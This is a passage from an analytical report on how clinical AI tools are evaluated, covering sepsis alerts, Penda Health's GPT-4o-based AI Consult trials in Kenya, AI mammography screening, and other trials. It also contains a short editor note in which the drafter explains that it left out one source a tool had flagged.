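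Many trials are also small. The generative AI trials had a median of 100 participants. With 50 in each arm, a trial has 80% power to detect a rise in correct diagnoses from 50% to about 76%, and will usually miss a much smaller rise. Small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it, and researchers are more likely to publish these trials than ones that find no effect.

### Whether drug phases fit

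Yuan proposes testing clinical AI in four phases, as drugs are tested. In phase I, researchers would check that the model does not distract clinicians or impair their diagnoses, and would identify where to use it. In phase II, they would test whether clinicians diagnose better with the model, using a few hundred patients. In phase III, they would enrol up to several thousand patients to show that the model outperforms existing solutions. After a regulator approves the model, researchers would study it in a wider range of patients in phase IV.

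Developers rarely work this way. They typically run a study on past records, a silent test, perhaps a small pilot and then one randomised trial. Many products go on sale without a randomised trial.

The phases also rely on exposing a few patients first and more later. An alert for a whole emergency department may involve hundreds of patients on its first day of use, so the natural way to start small is with one ward or a few clinicians. Unlike a drug's active ingredient, software and its surroundings also change. *Clinical deployment environments* concludes that no one can declare an algorithm "enduringly effective" at any single moment, and that hospitals need a way to keep evaluating it.

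Still, the idea behind Yuan's early phases is good. Drug researchers look for the right dose before they start a large trial, and clinical AI teams can likewise look for the right threshold, the right time for the alert and the right person to receive it. A team that goes straight from a silent test to a trial with 20,000 patients may find that the alert had no effect because it went to the wrong person.

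### Objections to trials, and replies

Fosset and colleagues rightly object that randomised trials are slow. A trial that takes two years to run and another year to publish may evaluate a model that no hospital still uses.

Much of the delay is avoidable. Researchers can embed the trial in the electronic record system, which assigns each patient to a group, shows or hides the model's output, and later supplies the outcomes, so extra patients cost little. The largest trial in Ceccarelli and colleagues' review covered 288,832 clinical interactions. A health system with 50,000 eligible admissions a year could enrol the 21,600 patients of the earlier example in about five months. Researchers can also use a rolling design, adding and retiring versions of the model while the trial continues. Each new version becomes a new arm, and analysts compare its patients with those treated in the other arms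 during the same months.

Not every update needs a new trial. Chen and Oberst worked out when data from a finished trial can show what a new version would do. For example, a hospital might want to change the alert threshold after a trial that tested alerts for patients with a risk score above 50.

If the alert threshold rises from 50 to 60, patients who score between 50 and 60 will no longer trigger alerts. The trial already measured how such patients fare without alerts, in the control arm, and how patients above 60 fare with them, in the intervention arm. If a higher share of the new alerts are correct, clinicians may trust them more, which would make the estimated benefit a minimum.

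If the alert threshold is lowered from 50 to 40, the trial provides no evidence of how alerts affect patients with scores between 40 and 50, because none of them triggered an alert in either arm. Chen and Oberst instead assume the worst and best possible outcomes for these patients, from 0% to 100% survival. If these patients make up 5% of the total, the estimate for the whole hospital is uncertain by five percentage points, ten times the half-point effect that the trial was meant to detect.

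The method also assumes that an alert from a more accurate model never leaves a patient worse off than the same alert from a less accurate one, and that clinicians treat a patient without an alert as they would if the system did not exist. The second assumption could easily be wrong, because staff may find the absence of an alert reassuring. Trial data can show that either assumption is false only if the trial included models of different accuracy, so Chen and Oberst recommend testing more than one model in the same trial.

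As a working rule, a hospital can rely on the old trial if an update only removes some alerts, but it needs new evidence if the update flags new kinds of patients or gives new kinds of advice. Better accuracy alone does not justify relying on the old trial, since Chen and Oberst describe a simulated case in which a more accurate model led to worse outcomes. The rule helps little with large language models, because a new version may word almost every answer differently.

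A trial result from one hospital may not hold in another, because the trial tests the AI together with the care around it. For example, a sepsis alert will have a larger effect in a hospital that often misses sepsis than in one that rarely does. Trials in several different hospitals can measure how much the effect varies.

Trials also miss rare harms. If none of 10,800 patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,600 (three divided by the number of patients, a standard approximation). If the system seriously harmed 1 patient in 5,000, a trial of that size would include about two cases, which investigators would probably put down to chance, but a million patients would include 200. Finding harms this rare requires monitoring for them after deployment.

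### Before-and-after studies: COMPOSER

Hospitals often switch a system on everywhere at once and compare results before and after. The comparison is fair only if nothing else changed. A more careful method is an interrupted time series. Analysts fit a statistical model to data from the months before the system was switched on, accounting for trends, seasons and how ill the patients were. They use the model to predict what would have happened without the system, then compare that prediction with the actual results.

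*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis. COMPOSER began sending alerts to nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health in December 2022. The study compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

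| | Before | Predicted without alerts | Observed with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5% to 51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3% to 84.4%) | 84.6% |

Boussina and colleagues report that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than predicted, equivalent to 22 fewer deaths. Mortality fell by 0.8 points from its earlier level, and the other 1.1 points come from the prediction that it would have risen without the alerts. A simple comparison of the two periods gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of about 1.1 points, so mortality may not have changed.

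The predicted rise is plausible because the alerts ran from December to April, when patients may be sicker. But the statistical model had little data on normal winters. The earlier data began in January 2021, and both winters they covered, in whole or part, had large covid-19 waves.

The number of patients raises another doubt. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the alerts and 7.9 a day afterwards, while deaths among them stayed at about three every four days. The death rate therefore fell only because the number of septic patients rose. A busier winter could have brought in more septic patients, and the alerts could have saved some of them. Alternatively, the alerts may have led staff to recognise more mild cases, although the median severity score at the onset of sepsis was the same in both periods, which counts against this explanation.

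The improvement in care is easier to believe, because the predicted rate was almost identical to the earlier one. It is less clear that this improvement could have prevented a sixth of the deaths, because the share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose by less than two percentage points. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. They also had no comparison group from the same months and acknowledge that the study cannot prove cause and effect.

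### Comparing patients by clinicians' responses: TREWS

TREWS is a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University, now sold by the company Bayesian Health. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports unusually high engagement at five hospitals, where clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* repeats the best-known result, that patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts.

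Every patient in that comparison had an alert. The researchers compared 4,220 septic patients for whom a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours with 2,657 for whom nobody did. Clinicians' actions determined the groups, rather than random assignment. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster when they already suspected sepsis or when the department was quiet, and those patients would have been treated faster even without TREWS.

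Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, demonstrated the danger by using past records from two health systems to simulate an alert that went off at a random time after each patient arrived. In the simulation, clinicians had a 60% chance of promptly confirming the alert if the patient already had a lactate result above a low cut-off, and no chance otherwise. Mortality was 3.3% in the "confirmed" group and 6.4% in the other group in one health system, and 3.6% and 5.1% in the second. The simulated alert could not have saved anyone, yet the difference persisted after adjustment for age, other illnesses and severity. It disappeared only after adjustment for whether patients had had a lactate test, which reflects doctors' suspicions.

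The TREWS researchers replied in Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*. They argued that real clinicians would ignore a random alert, and that the simulation assumed a far stronger link between testing and confirmation than their data showed. In their data, 74% of the promptly confirmed patients already had a lactate order, compared with 65% of the others, and 70% already had a blood culture order, compared with 51%. When they also adjusted for these orders, fluids and how busy the unit was, the relative reduction in deaths was 15%, with a confidence interval of 6% to 24%.

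The reply shows that the simulation exaggerated the problem, but not that TREWS saves lives. Doctors can suspect sepsis before they order anything, and no adjustment can account for an unrecorded suspicion. Even a perfect adjustment would only estimate the effect of confirming an alert promptly. A hospital deciding whether to install TREWS needs to know how its patients would do with and without the system, but every patient in the comparison came from a hospital that had it. Both sides have commercial interests. Saria is affiliated with Bayesian Health, and two of the critics, who helped develop COMPOSER, co-founded a different company.

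Reports of the TREWS study tend to omit these qualifications. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced mortality. CIDRAP repeated the 18% figure when it reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the product. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records only that the agency found the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Saria told MedCity News (2026) that clearance was "only the floor".

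### Getting a better comparison

Other studies of sepsis alerts have had similar results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts than without. Pooling makes an estimate more precise but does not remove bias. If many of the studies were before-and-after comparisons in which staff also began to diagnose milder cases, the pooled estimate has the same bias.

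Hospitals that cannot run a trial can improve on a simple before-and-after comparison by checking whether mortality also fell at a similar hospital that did not introduce the system. They can also look at patients whom the alerts should not affect, such as those with broken bones. If mortality fell among these patients too, something other than the alerts probably contributed to the fall.

A hospital group that plans to introduce a system in stages can randomise the order, which turns the rollout into a stepped-wedge trial at little extra cost. The size of the group matters more than the cost. Confirming a fall in sepsis deaths from 11.4% to 9.5% would take about 4,100 septic patients per arm, even if researchers randomised individual patients. San Diego's two departments would need almost three years to see that many, while ten health systems of the same size could see them in less than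 four months.

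## One tool, two studies: AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised year of practice and treats conditions ranging from coughs to chest pain. AI Consult checks these officers' work as they type. One study of the tool mainly counted clinicians' errors, and a later randomised trial counted patients whose treatment failed.

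### How the tool works

When an officer finishes typing in a field such as the history, diagnosis or medicines, the record system sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model's standing instructions include a summary of Kenyan guidelines, details of Penda's procedures and examples of problems for each warning level. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge, though they can still reject the advice.

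OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example. An officer had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The tool pointed out the anaemia, and the officer added it to the diagnosis.

The wording of AI Consult's instructions, rather than a numerical threshold, determines when it raises an alert. Penda adjusted this wording by trial and error. Early versions raised red alerts whenever the patient's history was incomplete, and Penda relaxed that rule because following it would have changed the officers' work too much.

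The first version of the tool, introduced in 2024, gave advice only when an officer asked for it. Penda's quality team audited 100 of its answers and found none that were harmful. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful answers in a random sample of 100 would be below one in a thousand, so the two teams probably had different standards for harm.

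In 67 of the 115 cases, the harmful advice ended up in the final notes. By contrast, the tool's advice fully removed a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 cases. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. The version with coloured warnings, which runs automatically, replaced this one in January 2025.

### The first study: fewer errors

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda switched on the new version for about half its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. Staff of Penda and OpenAI reported the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, and called the work a quality improvement study despite the random selection. OpenAI funded the study.

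The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement gives the first group as 20,859, which fits the total, so someone probably swapped two digits. The mistake does not affect the results.

To count errors, 108 physicians (29 from Kenya) read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover the period from 1 March.

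| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool (95% CI) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. For diagnostic errors, the rates were about 35% and 29%.

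The physicians judged the records, though, and the tool also changes what clinicians write. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who examined a patient properly but wrote little could look worse than one who recorded the same examination in full. This may help explain why errors in history-taking fell the most, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the physicians found fewer wrong medicines.

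When two physicians rated the same visit, they also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was only slightly to moderately better than chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because they did not know which group a visit belonged to, their disagreements would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

The improvement also depended on coaching. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, a similar share to clinicians who could not see the warnings. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individuals and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the month before this campaign,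 treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, and the confidence interval included no effect. A clinic that bought the software without the coaching might get a result closer to this 4% reduction.

### The first study: patients

Penda's staff telephone patients eight days after a visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool said they felt no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 percentage points fewer to 0.1 points more, and the interval would be wider if it accounted for patients who shared a clinician. More than 60% of patients had no follow-up data, so the study reports this result as exploratory. Unplanned return visits were about equally common in both groups, at 6.0% and 6.2%.

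The physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about one patient in 25 felt no better a week later. Most of the errors therefore cannot have stopped patients from feeling better within that week. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that pass without treatment, and some errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, may do no harm that the patient notices.

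Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Some patients may have gone elsewhere because a clinician had rightly refused them a drug. Using visits to other providers as a measure of quality could therefore make better prescribing look worse.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the group with the tool. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two of the patients died, one in each group, and the tool had generated red warnings about both. In the comparison group, the warnings were hidden from the clinician. The patient who died in the group with the tool was an infant with low oxygen levels, and the reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had seen the warnings.

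### The randomised trial

PATH (2025), a non-profit global health organisation, announced the trial in March 2025, while the first study was still under way. Agweyu and colleagues published the results in June 2026. They randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms.

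Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, so the adjusted result points in the opposite direction from the raw percentages, but neither is evidence of a clear difference.

Press coverage of the trial gave either the adjusted or the raw figures. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported the adjusted figure, a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave only the raw percentages, which suggest that failures rose slightly.

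The likeliest reason for the discrepancy is that the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The trial randomised officers, so the patients in each group came from wherever those officers happened to work. If officers with the tool saw more of their patients in clinics where treatment fails more often, their overall failure rate could be higher even if the tool helped in every clinic. This invented example has two clinics:

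| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 120 of 4,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 120 of 6,000 (2.0%) | 135 of 6,000 (2.25%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of failures in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher in the tool group because two thirds of that group attended clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjustment compares patients within the same clinic and combines the results, which here gives an odds ratio of about 0.75. With only 103 officers to randomise, an uneven mix can easily arise by chance. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the tool's effect, but it is compatible with no effect.

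The process outcomes were clearer. Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes without knowing who had used the tool, and judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with it. They also rated most of the tool's recommendations as safe and appropriate. As in the first study, the graders saw only the notes, so they may have rewarded fuller notes as well as better care. Antibiotic prescribing rates were similar in the two groups, but spending on antibiotics was lower with the tool. Patients were equally satisfied.

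### Five readings of the result

The trial cannot establish that the tool doesn't help patients. At a failure rate of 2.0% without the tool, the confidence interval runs from about 9 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to about 2 more. A halving of the failure rate is therefore unlikely, but a smaller, useful benefit is still possible.

A benefit too small for the trial to detect is at least as plausible. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial with 9,691 patients could reliably detect a fall from 2.0% to about 1.3%, but clustering by officer makes this trial less sensitive. If the true odds ratio were 0.77, the trial would have needed about 26,600 patients, even before allowing for clustering.

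Even that may be optimistic. If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, the rate would go from 2.0% to about 1.75%, and a trial would need about 92,000 patients to detect the change. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the trial's leaders, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

A small benefit could still be worth having, because the model costs about 4 cents per patient. If the adjusted estimate were exactly right, the tool would prevent between four and five failures per 1,000 patients, at about $9 each in model fees, plus the cost of training and coaching. But the trial does not exclude a true odds ratio of 1, in which case the tool would prevent no failures.

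The trial may also have measured the wrong outcome for a general-purpose tool. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow warning about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared up, and a 14-day follow-up might have recorded a success. A tool that covers every condition may produce many such benefits, each too rare or too slow to show up in one short-term measure.

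This objection is reasonable, but one story cannot show how often such things happen, and the tool could also cause slow harms that a 14-day follow-up would miss. Anyone who makes it should name a better outcome in advance. Researchers could, for example, follow patients for a year and count the serious conditions that officers missed at the first visit.

Penda's high starting standard might also have left little to improve. The company had already built reminders for common conditions into its record system, and it reports that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. But the physicians in the first study still found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, so there was plenty of room for improvement on that measure. Clinics with weaker care might gain more, but they may also lack the electronic records and coaching the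 tool depended on.

Finally, the model is out of date. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and by January 2026 OpenAI was selling healthcare products based on GPT-5.2. A newer model might give fewer poor recommendations and catch more errors. But OpenAI wrote in 2025 that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor" and that the main challenge was putting models into practice. If that is right, a better model alone would do little for patients whose clinicians ignore its warnings, or for those who would have recovered anyway.

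Of these readings, a small or absent short-term benefit fits the evidence best. Patient outcomes were slightly better with the tool in both studies, but the studies took place in the same network and neither difference was statistically significant. The choice of outcome and the standard of care at the start may explain why any benefit was small, but they are not evidence that a larger one exists.

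### What a buyer would have concluded

According to the first study, the tool could prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000 at Penda alone. The study also found no significant difference in how patients felt, but a buyer who had read only this study could easily have overlooked that result and assumed that thousands of patients would recover better.

When OpenAI (2026) launched its healthcare products in January, it told hospitals that a study with Penda had found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, but did not mention the patient outcomes. The trial's results were still five months away. Adegoke (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that, also in January, OpenAI and the foundation, which had funded the trial, announced a plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around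 them by 2028.

A buyer who had only the trial's main result might have made the opposite mistake, dismissing the tool as useless and overlooking the better notes and treatment plans. Those improvements could be reason enough to buy the tool if a clinic wants to supervise inexperienced staff or improve its records, but they are not yet a reason for a health ministry that wants fewer patients to return still ill.

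---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S1, the full text of the trial. The researcher wrote that a tool had marked it "not to be used" and left the decision to you, and I saw no answer. The section's trial figures come from your brief, NPR and the University of Birmingham, so it lacks the detailed results of the 1,000 red-alert reviews, the exclusions after randomisation and the actual clinic shares. If you clear S1, I can add these.

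## What other trials have found

The Kenyan trial left it unclear whether patients benefited. Results in trials of other systems have ranged from fewer deaths to no effect, and the software's accuracy was a poor predictor of them.

### Mammograms: the MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. After the radiographer had taken the mammograms, the image archive assigned them at random to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). One radiologist read mammograms that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored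 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

The researchers checked safety after the first 80,000 women. They had set a minimum of 3 cancers found per 1,000 women. The AI group had 6.1 and the standard group had 5.1. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, which needed two years of follow-up.

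| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the software, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, while recalling almost the same number of healthy women. In this case, the trial results matched earlier studies on past mammograms, which had suggested that AI could improve accuracy and save work.

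The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the new method was worse by more than a set margin, here 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless reported 12% fewer under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". By the sample-size formula given earlier, confirming a reduction of that size would take more than half a million women in each group.

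The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones were probably cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round or never. Finding a cancer a round early may save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, which would have risen to 78.4% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93.

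Many of the extra cancers seem to have mattered. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and treatment works best at that stage. About half of the extra in situ cancers (those still confined to where they began) were high-grade. The next screening round would be a better test, because fewer cancers should turn up then if the software found them early.

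How much work the software saves depends on what it replaces. In a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, it can't save work by replacing a second reading.

### Computer-aided detection in US mammography

Computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software, marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved it in 1998 after it had also shown promising accuracy on test sets of mammograms, and Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002.

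Early results from daily practice were poor. When seven US facilities introduced the software between 1998 and 2002, the share of mammograms that led to a recall rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies increased by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015) later compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The comparison was not randomised, but 107 of the radiologists had read mammograms both with and without the software, and their sensitivity was lower with it. By then US radiologists were using the software for most screening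 mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

A randomised trial in England had been more favourable. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) enrolled 31,057 women and, for most of them, compared two readers with one reader using the software. Of 227 cancers, the two readers found 199 and the single reader with software found 198, though the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%).

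The English result is hard to reconcile with the US one. Two readers normally find more small cancers than one, so software that can replace the second reader should also help a radiologist who works alone. Perhaps readers in the trial considered the software's marks more carefully than radiologists did in years of routine work. If so, even a good trial can overstate the benefit of a tool that depends on its users' attention.

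### CONCERN: warnings from nurses' records

Many hospitals have early warning systems that use vital signs and laboratory results to predict which patients will deteriorate. Accurate predictions have not always helped patients. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* used a previously validated algorithm and sent its alerts to a rapid response team at Barnes-Jewish Hospital. Among 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose alerts were sent to the team went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were withheld.

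CONCERN uses machine learning to predict deterioration in the next 24 hours, based on how often nurses check a patient and how much they write. Nurses who are worried about a patient do both more, sometimes before the vital signs change. The model combines many decision trees, and its prediction appears as a green, yellow or red icon in the list of patients that nurses and doctors see when they log in.

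Before the trial, CONCERN had an average AUROC of about 0.95 in internal validation, and its developers had also tested it at a second health system. Like other models that rely on staff activity, it might still have predicted only what clinicians already suspected. But CONCERN is meant to alert doctors to nurses' suspicions, which the doctors may not know about.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 units in four US hospitals and analysed 60,893 hospital stays.

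| First recorded event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

A hazard ratio below 1 means the event happened at a lower rate with CONCERN. Patients in the CONCERN group also went home sooner, after an average of 6.6 days instead of 7.2. The preprint describes this as an 11.2% reduction, but its figures give 8.6%.

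The increase in transfers shows how much a trial's conclusion can depend on the choice of outcome. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unplanned transfers among the bad outcomes that the system was supposed to reduce, but they rose by a quarter. If the researchers had measured only transfers, they would have reported that the system made things worse. They now argue that patients reached intensive care earlier, while treatment could still save them. The fall in deaths makes this plausible, but the researchers offered the explanation only after seeing the results.

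Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reported that the system cut the risk of death by over 35%. NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% with usual care, or one death avoided per 250 patients. This slightly overstates the benefit, because 12 of the 21 intensive care units happened to be in the usual-care group, which would raise its death rate. Applying the adjusted ratio to the usual-care rate gives about one death avoided per 300 patients.

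The researchers may also have missed some deaths. Their analysis followed each patient only to the first event, so it would not count the death of someone who first went to intensive care and died there. CONCERN increased transfers, so more deaths could have gone uncounted in its group. This can't explain the whole difference, because the CONCERN group had 133 fewer deaths than the roughly 314 expected at the usual-care rate, but only about 58 more transfers than expected. Still, a comparison of all deaths in hospital would be more convincing.

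The analysis also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. If red icons prompted doctors to discuss such orders, more dying patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group. A reduction of a third is also very large for a coloured icon, so the true effect is probably smaller. The trial is still some of the best evidence that a machine-learning warning can save lives, and a second trial elsewhere would be worth the cost.

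The evidence for other systems is mostly weaker. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports that mortality among high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced Epic's deterioration model. This before-and-after comparison has the same weaknesses as the study of COMPOSER.

### Alerts based on fixed rules

In SCREEN, the stepped-wedge trial described earlier, the sepsis alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. This rule misses many early cases of sepsis, so judging by its accuracy, one would have expected a modest benefit at best.

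The trial covered 60,055 admissions to wards in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts, and 3.1% when they could not. But after adjustment for calendar time and clustering, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

Covid-19 is one likely reason for the difference between the raw and adjusted figures. Wards switched to visible alerts as the pandemic went on, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The raw comparison is therefore biased against the alerts. But the adjusted result depends on how well the statistical model accounts for the effects of the pandemic, which are hard to model.

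Clinicians did respond to the alerts, giving intravenous fluids within 12 hours to 14.4% of patients whose alerts they could see, compared with 6.8% of patients whose alerts were hidden. More patients in the alert group also started dialysis, had a cardiac arrest call or caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. These differences, too, come from adjusted analyses.

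Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for never discussing whether the effect was large enough to matter to patients. It also objects that the article's conclusion does not specify that the outcome was in-hospital mortality, which counts a patient who went home and died the next day as a survivor.

Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested another fixed rule, for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The alert went off when a patient's creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rose by a set amount. Doctors define the condition largely by that rise, so the alert was accurate almost by definition. The trial randomised about 6,000 patients in six US hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died.

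At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. These hospitals treated only about an eighth of the trial's patients, so the difference may be partly due to chance, and the researchers found no clear explanation for it. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an accurate alert can do no harm.

### Advice from language models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) tested language models as a source of medical advice for ordinary people. The researchers gave 1,298 participants medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they chose.

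| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question, although readers who saw only the 94.9% would have expected a large benefit. Conversations with simulated patients did not predict the failure either, so they cannot replace tests with real people.

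All three models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. A newer model could hardly improve on 94.9% in naming conditions, but it might ask better questions or give clearer answers, and the trial can't show how much that would help. It would have much more room to improve in choosing what to do, which the 2024 models often got wrong on their own.

The trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model system for doctors, failed for a different reason. The system received the European Union's CE mark, which allows its sale for medical use, in March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three written cases of rare diseases in the trial.

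| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among three choices | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
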